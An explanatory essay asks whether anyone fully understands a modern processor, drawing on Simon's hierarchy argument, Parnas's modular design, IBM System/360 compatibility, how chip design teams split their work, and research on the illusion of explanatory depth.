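# Does anyone fully understand a modern processor, and what does understanding a system mean?

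## What a processor is made of, and what "fully understood" could mean

A processor, also called a central processing unit or CPU, is the chip that carries out a program's instructions. It reads an instruction from memory, performs the operation specified (usually a small one, such as adding two numbers or copying a number) and moves on to the next, billions of times a second. Companies such as Intel and AMD design these chips and publish manuals for them. People drew every circuit in them, or wrote the software that drew it. Even so, it is hard to say whether anybody understands a whole processor, partly because of what is in the chip and partly because "understand" can mean different things.

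### One addition, from program to transistor

Adding two numbers is simple enough to trace from source code to hardware. A programmer writes a line such as `total = price + tax` in a language like C++. A processor cannot run that line directly, so a program called a compiler first translates it into instructions from the processor's instruction set, the published list of instructions a processor accepts and what each must do. Widespread instruction sets include ARM, RISC-V and x86, which Intel and AMD processors use. TechSpot's *How CPUs are Designed and Built* gives about 100 instructions for the common versions of RISC-V. The exact number for x86 is not public, but the article gives a few thousand as the usual guess.

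An add instruction typically specifies two registers, which are small stores inside the processor that hold one number each, and where to put the sum. It doesn't specify how to compute the sum, which depends on the microarchitecture, the internal organisation that a particular processor uses to carry out its instruction set. Two chips with quite different microarchitectures can accept the same add instruction.

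*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes how the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip that ran the Apple I, carries out an instruction. One part of the processor fetches the next instruction from memory. A decoder converts it into electrical signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. For an addition, these signals bring the two numbers to the arithmetic logic unit (ALU), which adds them. The result goes back to a register or out to memory, and the cycle starts again.

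Inside the ALU, addition works much as children learn it at school, column by column with a carry, except that each digit is a bit, a 0 or a 1. Every column has its own one-bit adder. This small circuit takes in three bits (one from each number, and the carry from the column to its right) and puts out two, the digit to write down and the carry to pass on. Its whole behaviour fits in a truth table, a list of the outputs for every possible input:

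| First bit | Second bit | Carry in | Sum | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In binary, 5 + 3 is 0101 + 0011. The rightmost column has two 1s, so it gives 0 and carries 1. The next two columns each have one 1 plus the carry, so they also give 0 and carry 1. The fourth has only the carry, so it gives 1. The answer is 1000, which is 8. The 6502 has eight such columns, and most current processors have 64.

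The one-bit adder consists of logic gates, circuits that apply one fixed rule to their inputs. A NAND gate, for instance, outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. Nine NAND gates, wired correctly, reproduce the table above, though chip designers often prefer arrangements that take less room. Each gate consists of a few transistors. A transistor is an electrical switch with three terminals. The voltage on one terminal controls whether current can flow between the other two. In a NAND gate of the 6502's generation, two transistors sit one behind the other between the output wire and ground, while a third component pulls the output towards the supply voltage. The output drops to 0 only when both transistors conduct, which gives the NAND rule.

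The program, instruction set, microarchitecture, gates and transistors are layers of description, and a person can use each one without knowing the details of the one below. A programmer can type a plus sign without thinking about carries, and an engineer can design an ALU while taking the NAND gate as given. This is a large part of why people can build these machines with partial knowledge.

### What a modern processor adds

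Jonas and Kording count 3,510 transistors in the 6502, all of the "enhancement-mode" type that does the switching. Apple (2025) gives 184 billion for its M3 Ultra, some 52 million times as many. The 184 billion covers two joined pieces of silicon, which hold a large graphics processor as well as the CPU. Apple (2026) announced the newer M5 Ultra, which joins four pieces, without giving a transistor count. GamesBeat's *Nvidia touts adoption for Vera CPU from world’s tech leaders* (2026) reports 227 billion transistors in NVIDIA's Vera, a data-centre chip sold purely as a CPU, and 64 billion in its predecessor.

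A person who looked at one transistor a second would get through the 6502 in just under an hour and the M3 Ultra in about 5,800 years. But the newer chips are easier to understand than their transistor counts suggest, because so much of their circuitry is repeated. On-chip memory is one tiny circuit copied many millions of times, and Vera's 88 cores share a single design.

Unlike the 6502, a modern processor doesn't work through a program one instruction after another. Mainstream processors stopped doing so decades ago, according to *Modern Microprocessors* (Patterson, 2001), a guide for programmers revised in March 2026. Suppose an instruction needs four steps (fetch, decode, execute, write the result) and each step takes one clock tick. A processor that handles one instruction at a time finishes one every four ticks. With pipelining, the processor overlaps instructions like cars on an assembly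 line. While one instruction is being executed, the next is being decoded and the one after that is being fetched. The processor can then finish an instruction on every tick at the same clock speed. Many recent designs divide the work into 14 to 19 stages and also run several instructions side by side.

Instructions can't fully overlap when one needs another's result. An addition that uses the product of a multiplication, for example, has to wait several ticks for the multiplication to finish. Most fast processors therefore use out-of-order execution, which means they look further along the program for instructions whose inputs are ready and run those in the meantime. To do this, the circuits must track which instructions depend on which. They also map the few registers that the instruction set names onto a larger number of physical ones, so that two unrelated uses of the same name don't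 conflict. Programmers on x86 can mostly ignore the reordering because, as *What's new in CPUs since the 80s?* explains, registers and memory must change, for any single CPU, as if the instructions had run in order.

Branches are another difficulty. A branch is an instruction that selects what comes next according to some condition, and Patterson puts the average at one in every six instructions. A deep pipeline should already hold many later instructions by the time the condition is settled, so the processor usually predicts which path the branch will take and starts on it, which is called speculative execution. A circuit called a branch predictor makes the prediction from a record of how earlier branches went. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the work and restarts from the right place. The best predictors are right about 95 to 97 per cent of the time. NVIDIA also lists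 "value prediction" among Vera's features, a technique in which the processor guesses the result of an instruction so that a later one, such as an addition that uses the result, can start before it has been computed.

Main memory is much slower than the processor. In Patterson's worked example, a 4 GHz processor waits 108 ticks for a number from main memory. To avoid the wait, processors keep copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. There are usually three levels. According to TechSpot, the first holds around 100 kilobytes and responds in a few ticks, while the third holds tens of megabytes and serves all the cores. Vera's third level holds 164 megabytes. A program specifies only an address, and the hardware returns the contents from whichever level has them. The same load-and-add sequence can therefore take a handful of ticks or more than a hundred,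 depending on what ran before it.

A modern chip has several cores, each a complete processor running its own stream of instructions. The cores usually have their own caches, so the chip also needs hardware to keep their copies of the same data consistent.

Modern x86 processors translate each instruction into simpler internal operations before executing it. Patterson reports that most instructions become one, two or three of these operations, that complicated ones need more, and that for the most complicated the processor uses microcode, which consists of internal programs stored on the chip. Some instructions therefore depend on a layer of software beneath the instruction set, even though the instruction set looks like the boundary between software and hardware.

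### Four questions in one

Jonas and Kording count microprocessors among the complex systems "that we understand at all levels". TechSpot observes that manufacturers keep their technology secret, so that "it's impossible to know exactly what goes on inside". Both statements are reasonable because they concern different chips and different people. Jonas and Kording are discussing an old chip, which enthusiasts have photographed under a microscope and mapped transistor by transistor, and by "we" they mean a profession that teaches the principles to undergraduates. TechSpot is describing a new chip to readers who don't work for its maker. The question of whether anyone fully understands a processor leaves at least four things open: who must understand it, what they must understand, in how much depth, and whether they must hold all of it in mind at once. Even for the adder, the answer depends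 on how one settles these points.

Whether anyone fully understands a processor depends partly on what "anyone" means. A student can master the one-bit adder, gates included, in an afternoon, but understanding the same adder as a physical object in a current chip takes several kinds of expertise. One engineer knows why the gates give the right truth table, another knows how large each transistor must be to switch in time, and a third knows how to make millions of such transistors without a fault. Perhaps none of them could do the others' work. If "anyone" means one person, there may be nobody who fully understands this adder. A team whose members talk to each other has a better claim. The most generous reading counts all the specialists together and requires only that at least one of them can answer any given question about the adder, which could be true even if no two of them had ever met.

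Fully understanding a processor could mean understanding every part, or every interaction between parts as well. A simple 64-bit adder is 64 copies of one circuit, so anyone who knows the eight-row table knows every part of it. But a carry may have to travel the whole length of the chain. In the nine-gate version, it passes through two gates per column, or about 128 gates in a row in the worst case. Patterson gives 12 to 25 gates as the depth of a typical pipeline stage. The chain would always give the right sum, but it would be far too slow, and the table doesn't show this. Designers of fast processors use adders that work out the carries for groups of columns ahead of time.

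Interactions further from the adder can also make an addition go wrong. *What's new in CPUs since the 80s?* describes a program in which two streams of instructions each add 1 to the same number in memory 10,000 times. The total should be 20,000, but on two machines it came out anywhere between 10,000 and 20,000, with a different spread of results on each. The adders worked correctly. The x86 instruction that adds 1 to a number in memory is internally three operations (load, add, store), and if one core loads the number after another core has loaded it but before that core has stored its result, one of the two additions is lost. A special prefix on the instruction prevents this, and with it the total was always 20,000. Someone could understand every gate in the adder and still not know why the program gives wrong totals without the prefix.

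The truth table describes a gate in 0s and 1s, and for many purposes nobody needs to go deeper. But the chip works with voltages, and a transistor that is "off" still leaks a little current. Patterson notes that the leakage grows as the voltage rises and generally as the chip gets hotter, so an engineer who has to keep the chip cool needs to understand more than the gates. The physics of electrons in silicon explains the leakage, and more fundamental physics lies below that. If "fully" meant all the way down, nobody would fully understand even a door hinge, so anyone who asks the question about processors has to choose a level at which to stop. Gates and transistors are both sensible choices, and a person can fully understand a processor at the level of gates but not at the level of transistors.

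The last ambiguity is whether understanding a system means having every detail in mind at once or being able to work out any detail when needed. A truth table for a whole 64-bit adder would need a row for every pair of inputs, which is 2<sup>128</sup> rows, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. No one could hold that table in mind or write it down, but anyone who has learned the eight-row table can work out any row of it with a pencil in a few minutes. The same distinction applies to the 6502 on a larger scale. By Jonas and Kording's figure, a simulation that tracks every wire and transistor in it produces roughly 1.5 gigabytes of data per second of running. They write that every aspect of this chip's behaviour is understood. They can mean that someone with the wiring diagram and enough patience could work out why any wire is on or off at any moment, but they can hardly mean that someone has all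 of that in mind.

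## How layers and modules make partial knowledge enough

An engineer can design a working adder without knowing how the caches work, even though the two share a chip and constantly exchange numbers. Not every system allows this. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives a well-known account of the systems that do. Simon was a professor of administration, and he had firms, cells and economies in mind as much as machines.

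He starts with hierarchies, meaning systems made of subsystems, which are made of smaller subsystems, down to whatever level the investigator chooses to treat as elementary. No part has to control another. A processor is a hierarchy in this sense, from its cores down to its transistors.

### The watchmakers

Simon uses a parable to argue that hierarchies are far easier to assemble than other complex systems. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning, and whoever answers has to put down the unfinished watch. Tempus's watch then falls back into single parts. Hora joins ten parts into a subassembly that holds together by itself, ten of those into a larger one, and ten of the larger ones into the watch. Each watch takes him 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies of ten pieces each, and when a call interrupts him, he loses only the one he is working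 on.

Suppose the probability of an interruption is p = 0.01 for each part added. Tempus needs 1,000 additions in a row without a call, which happens about once in 23,000 attempts. Hora needs ten in a row, and nine attempts in ten succeed. Simon estimates the difference in working time from three ratios:

1. Hora has to complete 111 times as many assemblies per watch.
2. Tempus loses about 20 times as much work at each interruption (100 parts against 5).
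3. Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly completed.

Dividing the product of the last two by the first gives about 3,600, which Simon rounds to 4,000.

An exact calculation is also possible. Let E(n) be the average number of additions it takes to get n in a row. To reach n, a watchmaker must first reach n − 1 and then add one more part, and with probability p that last addition fails and everything starts again. So E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + p·E(n), and since E(0) = 0, this works out as

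E(n) = ((1 − p)<sup>−n</sup> − 1) / p.

Tempus, with n = 1,000, needs about 2.3 million additions per watch on average. Hora, with n = 10, needs 10.57 per assembly, or about 1,174 for all 111. The ratio is close to 2,000, half of Simon's figure. Simon's is higher because he counts only five parts per attempt for Hora, roughly the number added before an interruption, but most attempts are completed and use all ten.

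A factor of 2,000 supports the same conclusion as a factor of 4,000, but the result depends heavily on how often the telephone rings. At one interruption per thousand additions, Tempus needs about 1,720 additions and Hora 1,116. With no interruptions, Tempus is faster, with 1,000 additions against 1,110, because Hora also has to join the subassemblies. Dividing a system into parts adds work, which may not be worthwhile for a small job with few interruptions.

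The parable explains why Hora's watches get finished, but they might still be as hard to understand as Tempus's. A subassembly that holds together on the bench could contain a wheel that meshes with wheels in thirty other subassemblies, and then nobody could say what the subassembly does without studying the other thirty. To show that a system built this way is also easier to understand, Simon needs a further claim about how strongly the parts of a finished system affect one another.

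### From assembly to comprehension

Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within subsystems and weakly, but not negligibly, between them. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at one temperature.

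The mathematical version is a table of numbers r<sub>ij</sub>, each giving the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference between them. The number is large if the two share a partition, small if a room wall separates them, and zero if they don't touch. If the cubicles are listed room by room, all the large numbers fall into square blocks along the table's diagonal. Simon and the economist Albert Ando had shown that in any system with such a table, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. A room, for example, depends on the average temperature next door, not on which cubicle there is warmest. Simon's diagram has eight cubicles in three rooms, so once the temperature within each room has evened out, three thermometers, one per room, give as much information as eight.

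The second property makes partial knowledge enough. A thousand parts form 499,500 pairs, too many for one person to check for effects between the parts. If Hora's watch is nearly decomposable, the ten pieces inside an assembly affect each other individually, but separate assemblies affect each other only as wholes. Ten pieces form 45 pairs, so the watch's 111 assemblies have 4,995 pairs in all, a hundredth of the original number. A person working on one assembly has to consider only its 45 pairs and the total effect of everything outside it. An adder depends on the caches in roughly this way. It needs the right number and a signal that the number has arrived, but the sum is the same whichever cache the number came from. A chip is only nearly decomposable because heat, for example, spreads across it regardless of how the designers divided it.

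Dividing a system into modules also helps people search for a solution. Simon imagines a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A thief who tries combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500, because the thief can settle one dial at a time. Similarly, a test or proof that covers a single module lets an engineer settle that module and then stop thinking about it.

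Simon also suggests that complex systems without a hierarchy, if there are important ones, may largely "escape our observation and our understanding". To analyse them, a person would have to follow the interactions of all the elementary parts, which is too much to remember or compute. He leaves open whether people understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it looks hierarchic because they miss the parts that aren't. The suggestion is hard to test because people would tend not to notice counterexamples. A simpler explanation for the hierarchy in processors is that people had to design them and chose a structure they could think about. That explanation doesn't apply to trained neural networks, because nobody lays them out part by part.

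### Where to make the cuts

Some systems are nearly decomposable, but knowing this doesn't show a designer where to divide a new one. Ten years after Simon, at the same university, the computer scientist David Parnas took up that problem for software in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). Programmers already believed in modules, but Parnas observed that the literature usually gave no criterion for choosing them. He treats a module as a work assignment for one person or group, which need not match any single piece of the running program.

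His example is a program that makes an index. It reads lines of text, such as titles, and produces every version of each line that results from repeatedly moving the first word to the end. "Birds of Norway" also gives "of Norway Birds" and "Norway Birds of". The program then prints the versions of all the lines in alphabetical order, so a reader can find a title under any of its words. A good programmer could write it in a week or two, and Parnas admits that such a small program doesn't need modules. He treats it as if it were a large project because a truly large one would be impractical to discuss thoroughly.

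The first of his two divisions follows the order of the work, as most programmers would do it. An input module reads the lines and stores them in memory, packing four characters into each memory word. A second module lists the shifted versions, recording for each one the number of its original line and the address where it begins. A third sorts this list, a fourth prints it, and a fifth calls the other four in turn. The modules are small and their interfaces are well defined, consisting mainly of the tables that one module leaves in memory for the next.

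In the second division, a module called line storage holds the text, and no other module accesses the text directly. A module that needs a character calls CHAR(r, w, c), which returns character c of word w in line r. The module for shifted lines provides a similar function, so the rest of the program can treat those lines as though they were all stored, even if they are not. The sorting module provides ITH(i), which returns the number of the shifted line that comes i-th in alphabetical order. The other three of the six modules handle input, output and control.

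Parnas then lists five decisions that somebody might later want to change, and works out which modules each change would affect:

| Decision that changes | Modules affected in the first division | Modules affected in the second |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in memory at once | All of them | Line storage |
| Packing four characters to a word | All of them | Line storage |
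| Listing where shifted lines begin, instead of storing them in full | Shifting, sorting, output | Shifting |
| Sorting the whole list once, before printing | At least sorting and output | Sorting |

The second division follows the rule that Parnas calls information hiding. The designer lists the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and assigns each one to a module that hides it from the others. Only the person responsible for line storage has to know how the program packs its characters, and the packing can change without anyone else needing to know.

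The same dependencies affect anyone who reads the program. To understand the output module in the first division, a reader has to understand the tables it uses, and parts of those tables make sense only to someone who knows how the input, shifting and sorting modules work. Parnas concludes that the first system "will only be comprehensible as a whole". A reader of the second system's output module needs to know what a few functions return. Parnas ran no experiment on readers, and he calls it his "subjective judgment" that the second system avoids the problem. But anyone can trace the dependencies in the table. The first division also had small modules with well-defined interfaces, so the dependencies show that these features don't guarantee that a person can study one module at a time.

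Parnas points out, however, that both divisions may use the same data formats and algorithms, in which case the machine instructions that finally run could conceivably be identical. The systems would still differ, because people change, document and understand a program through other representations rather than the running version, and those representations differ between the two. Calling a function for every character is slow, so Parnas also proposes a tool that would copy the function's instructions to wherever a module needs them, after which the separation between modules "may not be clear in the final code".

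If two systems can run identically and still differ in how well people can understand them, then understanding depends on the descriptions that come with a system as well as on the system itself. An engineer who has a chip and its design documents is in a much better position to understand it than one who has the same chip and a microscope.

An interface can also reveal too much, and Parnas says he made this design error in his own second division. He specified that the shifting module numbers all the versions of line 1 first, then all those of line 2, and so on. No other module needed that order, and specifying it ruled out a program that generates the shifted lines in alphabetical order from the start, which would have left the sorting module with nothing to do.

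Parnas distinguishes information hiding from layering. A program has layers, in his sense, if its parts can be ranked so that higher ones use lower ones and never the reverse. A designer can then remove the upper layers and build something else on the lower ones. But the interfaces between layers could still expose every important design decision, so a designer has to achieve layering and information hiding separately. A processor's instruction set can provide both, because it is the boundary between two layers and hides the details of the lower one from people who work in the upper one.

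### The instruction set as a contract

By the early 1960s IBM was selling several families of computers that had developed separately. Amdahl, Blaauw and Brooks (1964), in *Architecture of the IBM System/360*, describe the replacement for these families, a line of six models that all ran the same programs but differed in performance by a factor of 50. This depended on separating the programmer's view of the machine from the engineer's. The paper explains that the programmer and the engineer may each see registers and counters that don't exist for the other. In the computers of the 1950s the two views had coincided. The paper calls the programmer's view the "architecture", which covers the instruction set and the rules for memory, interruptions, and input and output.

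IBM promised that a valid program that ran on one model would run on any other with at least the memory, devices and optional features the program needed. In the machine's manual, IBM (1967) promised identical results on any model, with some limits. The two systems must have equivalent facilities, and the program must not depend on how long instructions or devices take. IBM also excluded certain details, mostly to do with invalid programs and malfunctions, where identical behaviour wouldn't be worth the trouble.

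Everything else was up to the engineers. The manual specifies 16 general registers of 32 bits each and how instructions refer to them, but leaves open whether a register is a special circuit, part of a small separate store or a reserved area of main memory. A list headed "Functions that May Differ Among Models" takes up most of four pages. If an error cuts an instruction short, the machine may have stored all of the result, part of it or none. If an instruction goes wrong in two ways at once, the machine reports only one of them, and which one may vary between models and even between occasions. IBM also warned about the lost additions that x86 programmers would meet decades later, and named one instruction, TEST AND SET, during which no other processor can intervene.

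Case and Padegs (1978) explain in *Architecture of the IBM System/370*, a paper on the successor line, that IBM normally declared results unpredictable on purpose. The specification had to suit machines that nobody had designed yet, and guaranteeing some marginal result might prove expensive on one of them. Parnas made the mistake of not leaving the order of the shifted lines open in this way.

Leaving a detail open works only if programmers don't come to rely on how a particular machine handles it. IBM guarded against such reliance when it enforced a rule about where data could start in memory. A model that fetched eight bytes at a time worked best if no number straddled two fetches, so the rule required a four-byte number, for instance, to start at an address divisible by four. The smallest model fetched one byte at a time and didn't need the rule, but IBM made it enforce the rule anyway.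 Otherwise, Amdahl and colleagues explain, customers could have written invalid programs that worked well on small machines and failed on large ones.

### Different machines under one manual

Behind this common specification the models were very different machines. Stevens (1964), in *The Structure of System/360*, describes their insides, and the two ends of the range compare as follows:

| | Model 30 | Model 70 |
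|---|---|---|
| Data from one memory access | 1 byte | 8 bytes |
| Delay per stage of logic | 30 nanoseconds | 6 nanoseconds |
| How data move | Almost all through one adder, a byte at a time | Through a 64-bit main adder, three smaller adders and several other paths |
| Overlap | Works serially | Three units prepare instructions, execute them and manage memory at the same time |
| What directs each step | A microprogram in read-only storage | Wired circuits |

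Model 30 has to add two 32-bit numbers by passing them through its adder in four pieces, while Model 70's main adder can take them whole. Both machines put the same sum in the same register. A programmer who knew only the manual could write the addition correctly for either machine, and an engineer could design either one without seeing the program.

The engineers could change how a model's control worked partway through the design without changing its instruction set. They had planned wired control circuits for Models 60 and 62, but found during the design that these would take too many components, and switched to a microprogram when a fast enough read-only store became available. According to *The IBM System/360*, the introduction to a textbook section on these machines, IBM also gave various models extra microprograms for the instruction sets of its older computers, so that the same hardware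 could serve as two different processors. A Model 65 ran programs for the old IBM 7090 faster than the 7090 itself had.

Case and Padegs, looking back from inside IBM, report that "compatibility really worked". Their best evidence is that IBM had planned to check every piece of software on every model, but cut much of this cross-checking as its staff came to trust that a program that ran on one model would run on the others. So the instruction set reduced what people had to know, even within the company that made the machines.

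Keeping that trust took a lot of work. A single specification defined what engineers had to build and what programmers could expect. One person, the chief architect, was responsible for its contents, and IBM audited each design against it. Engineers had instructions to ask about anything unclear rather than make assumptions, and some valid questions still came up years later. Even so, most machines deviated from the specification in a few ways, usually in details as small as the exact meaning of a light on the control panel.

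Some promises caused problems later. The System/360 specification guaranteed that main memory would keep its contents while the power was off. The magnetic cores of 1964 did this easily, but the semiconductor memory of the System/370 couldn't, so IBM had to withdraw the guarantee. Addresses caused more trouble. They were 24 bits long, enough for about 16.8 million bytes, but were stored in 32-bit words, and IBM's own operating systems and compilers used the eight spare bits for other purposes. When customers needed more memory, lengthening the addresses required extensive changes to that software.

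The instruction set also doesn't specify speed, so a programmer who knows nothing below it can write a program that is correct but very slow. The System/370 made this easier to do when it introduced virtual storage, which moves blocks of data to and from disk so that a program can use more memory than the machine has. This happens without the program's involvement, so the programmer can get the right answer without knowing about it. But a program that uses memory in a poor pattern can force the machine to move blocks constantly, and Case and Padegs warn that developers of large or frequently used programs shouldn't remain ignorant of how those programs use memory.

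## What a single designer of a modern processor knows

A programmer can use an instruction set without knowing what lies below it. The engineers who build the lower layers know much more, but each works on a small part. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that a new leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months, even with hundreds of engineers. According to the paper, each main step can take as much labour as a major software project. The three work for Verkor, which makes an AI system for designing chips, so they have a reason to stress how slow the usual method is. Their figures are for leading-edge chips in general, and a fast processor is among the harder ones to design.

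### Who knows what

Job titles vary between companies, but a large processor project needs at least five kinds of engineer.

Architects choose the microarchitecture, including the pipeline length, the cache sizes and the number of instructions a core can start at once. They test ideas on a simulator, usually a C++ program that estimates how many clock cycles the planned chip would need to run various programs, so some of their knowledge is experimental. An architect can change the branch predictor, see that one test program has become slower, and have to investigate to find out why.

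Logic designers turn the architects' plans into exact descriptions of individual modules. A processor has hundreds of modules, according to TechSpot, and a logic designer may know every detail of a few. Verification engineers look for cases where the modules depart from the specification. Krishna and colleagues report that, by common estimates, this work takes more than half of the budget. Circuit and layout engineers design the physical form of the gates and wires. Process engineers develop the steps that produce these on silicon, often at a different company, because firms such as Apple, AMD and NVIDIA outsource the manufacturing of their chips.

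All five contribute to a single 64-bit addition:

| Engineer | What they decide or check | What they can mostly take as given |
|---|---|---|
| Architect | How many adders a core has and how many ticks an addition may take | The circuit inside the adder |
| Logic designer | When the two numbers reach the adder and where the sum goes | The shapes of the transistors |
| Verification engineer | Whether the right register gets the right sum, even after a wrong branch prediction | The layout |
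| Circuit and layout engineer | Whether the last carry arrives before the tick ends | Which program needs the sum |
| Process engineer | Whether the transistors and wires have the right dimensions and electrical properties | That they form an adder |

Experienced engineers also know something about neighbouring teams' work. An architect who wants an addition and a cache access to fit into one clock cycle needs a rough idea of how long each takes, or the layout engineers will send the plan back. But the architect can know how long a cache access takes without knowing how the cache works.

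### From a line of code to a layout

Logic designers rarely draw gates. They write in a hardware description language such as Verilog, which specifies what the chip's registers hold and how their contents change from one tick to the next. In Verilog, a 64-bit adder can be a single line:

`assign sum = a + b;`

The line looks like software but describes a circuit that is always present and works at the same time as every other circuit on the chip. A synthesis program chooses the kind of adder, since the line doesn't specify one. The program takes the code, the clock speed the designers want and a library of standard cells, which are ready-made gates of known size and delay. It can use a compact chain of one-bit adders if there is plenty of time within the tick, and otherwise uses a larger circuit that works out carries ahead of time. It then simplifies the logic and selects a version of each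 cell strong enough to drive the wires attached to it. The program produces a netlist, which lists all the cells and the connections between them.

A second program, for placement and routing, gives each cell a position on the chip, draws the wires in several layers of metal and distributes the clock signal. It outputs a file of geometric shapes, which the manufacturer uses to prepare the patterns for each layer of the chip.

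Even in the simple nine-gate version, that one line of Verilog becomes 576 NAND gates. A modern NAND gate has four transistors, so the line becomes 2,304 transistors. Nobody reads a whole processor's netlist or layout from beginning to end. Engineers instead read reports on them, such as a list of the paths on which signals arrive latest. If a path is too slow, they examine it, then change the code or the program's settings and run the process again. They know which rules the layout satisfies and can examine any part of it. Similarly, programmers seldom read the instructions that a compiler produces.

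Engineers still draw some circuits by hand, such as the memory cell that a cache repeats millions of times, because a small saving in each cell adds up to a large saving across the cache.

Design teams also buy parts of the chip as finished blocks. The manufacturer or a specialist firm supplies the standard cells, and other firms sell memories, circuits for communicating with other chips, and complete cores, which many companies license from Arm. The buyer gets a description of the interface and a model to simulate. The contents may come as encrypted code or as a finished layout, and then it's quite possible that nobody at the company that designed the chip knows how the block works inside. Somebody at the supplier presumably does, but the chip's designers may never meet that person. This is information hiding in Parnas's sense, but it also has a commercial motive.

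### How long it would take to read a processor

A person who inspected one transistor a second would get through the 6502 in under an hour. At that pace, a chip with 100 billion transistors would take about 3,200 years, so no one can inspect it part by part.

But much of that time would be spent on copies of the same circuits. A bit in a cache usually takes six transistors, so a megabyte takes about 48 million, which would take a year and a half to read. A student needs to learn only one six-transistor cell and the circuits that select a row of cells, and a second megabyte adds almost nothing to learn. Simon similarly observed in 1962 that a structure with a lot of repetition can have a description much shorter than the structure itself. The time needed to learn a processor should depend on the length of its description.

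The design code is a reasonable stand-in for it. Krishna and colleagues give "millions of lines of Verilog" as the size of a very large code base. At ten seconds per line, reading a million lines takes about 2,800 hours, or nearly a year and a half of full-time work, and reading three million takes more than four years. Intel's manual for x86 programmers adds roughly 5,000 pages, or another six weeks at three minutes a page. Accounting for repetition therefore reduces 3,200 years to perhaps five, which is within one person's career.

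The code that remains once the repetition is removed is harder to read than the repeated code, because it is mostly irregular control logic, such as the x86 instruction decoder, which TechSpot calls typically the most complex part of the whole design. A designer can read a line of a decoder in ten seconds but often needs longer to see why it is there. The reason may depend on a line in another module, or on a decision that somebody made in a meeting and never wrote down. Reading the code also reveals little about heat or circuit speed, which depend on the layout and the manufacturing process. Other people also keep changing the code. A new chip takes 18 to 36 months, so someone who started reading three million lines at the beginning of the project would still be reading when the chip went on sale.

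One person could probably learn the principles of every module and the details of any module they chose. Learning the details of every module would take years, during which that person would design nothing. Companies have little reason to pay for this, because they divide processors into modules so that nobody has to learn all the details.

### How well people judge their own understanding

One could simply ask processor designers how much of their chip they understand. A line of psychological research suggests some caution about the answers.

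In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on the "illusion of explanatory depth". Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants first learned a 1-to-7 scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked and rated their understanding again. After that they answered a question that only someone who knew the mechanism could get right, read an expert's explanation and gave further ratings.

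The ratings fell after people tried to explain. Later researchers calculated an effect size of 0.49 from two of the studies, meaning the average rating dropped by about half a standard deviation. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as the names of capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Rozenblit and Keil therefore argued that the illusion wasn't just general overconfidence.

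Later work confirmed the drop but made its cause less clear. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments with 240, 327 and 264 people. Participants rated how well they understood six items, explained one, then rated all six again. Ratings fell for the explained item and for the other five. In the third experiment, people who had tried to explain one thing, such as a zipper, also became less sure that they understood unrelated things, such as how snow forms. This is odd if explaining works by revealing particular gaps in what someone knows about zippers. In the last two experiments, a control group copied out a description of a room instead, and its ratings fell too, by half as much as the explainers' in the second experiment. So in studies without such a group, some of the effect probably comes from asking the same question twice.

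Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, also found that ratings fell for devices that participants hadn't explained. In a second experiment, the fall partly lasted for a week, and another round of explaining lowered the ratings again. Regression to the mean, which Wilson mentions as a rival explanation, doesn't easily account for a fall in the average, because it would raise low ratings as well as lower high ones when people repeat them.

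Two of the proposed causes matter particularly for engineers. People mistake knowing how to use a device for knowing how it works, which *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes as answering an easier question in place of a harder one. They also don't separate their own knowledge from other people's. Wilson cites an experiment in which participants read about invented phenomena and rated their own understanding higher when they learned that scientists understood the phenomena and that the explanation was easy to get. Both causes apply to a processor project, where an engineer uses the neighbouring modules every day through their interfaces and the person who understands each one may sit down the corridor. Some designers therefore probably overestimate how well they know the rest of the chip.

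The experiments offer less direct evidence about what experts know of their own subject. Fisher and Keil (2016), in *The Curse of Expertise*, compared familiar everyday topics with the subjects that people had studied at university. More educated participants judged their grasp of the everyday topics accurately, but overrated their ability to explain topics from their own degree. Fisher and Keil attribute this to participants remembering that they had once known the details without noticing how many they had forgotten. An engineer who worked on a module that morning has had little time to forget it and has to defend it at the next design review, so the result probably applies better to a module that the engineer finished two chips ago.

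In all these studies, a drop in the ratings shows that people rate their understanding lower after it is tested, but not that they know little. Someone's rating could fall from 7 to 6 even though they understand a can opener well enough to build one. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) considers the view that scientists' explanations may be almost as patchy as laypeople's, and argues that science succeeds anyway because scientists learn to draw on what others understand. If Keil is right, a designer with gaps in their knowledge of the chip is in the normal position for an expert, and knowing whom to ask is the more useful skill.

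### Pencils and programs

In his 1958 essay "I, Pencil", the economic writer Leonard Read argued that nobody knew how to make a pencil. The essay, written as a pencil's autobiography, traces the cedar, graphite, brass and other materials back to the loggers, miners and factory workers who supply them. None of these people could make a pencil alone, and neither could the president of the pencil company. Read wanted to make the political point that people can cooperate through markets without anyone directing the whole.

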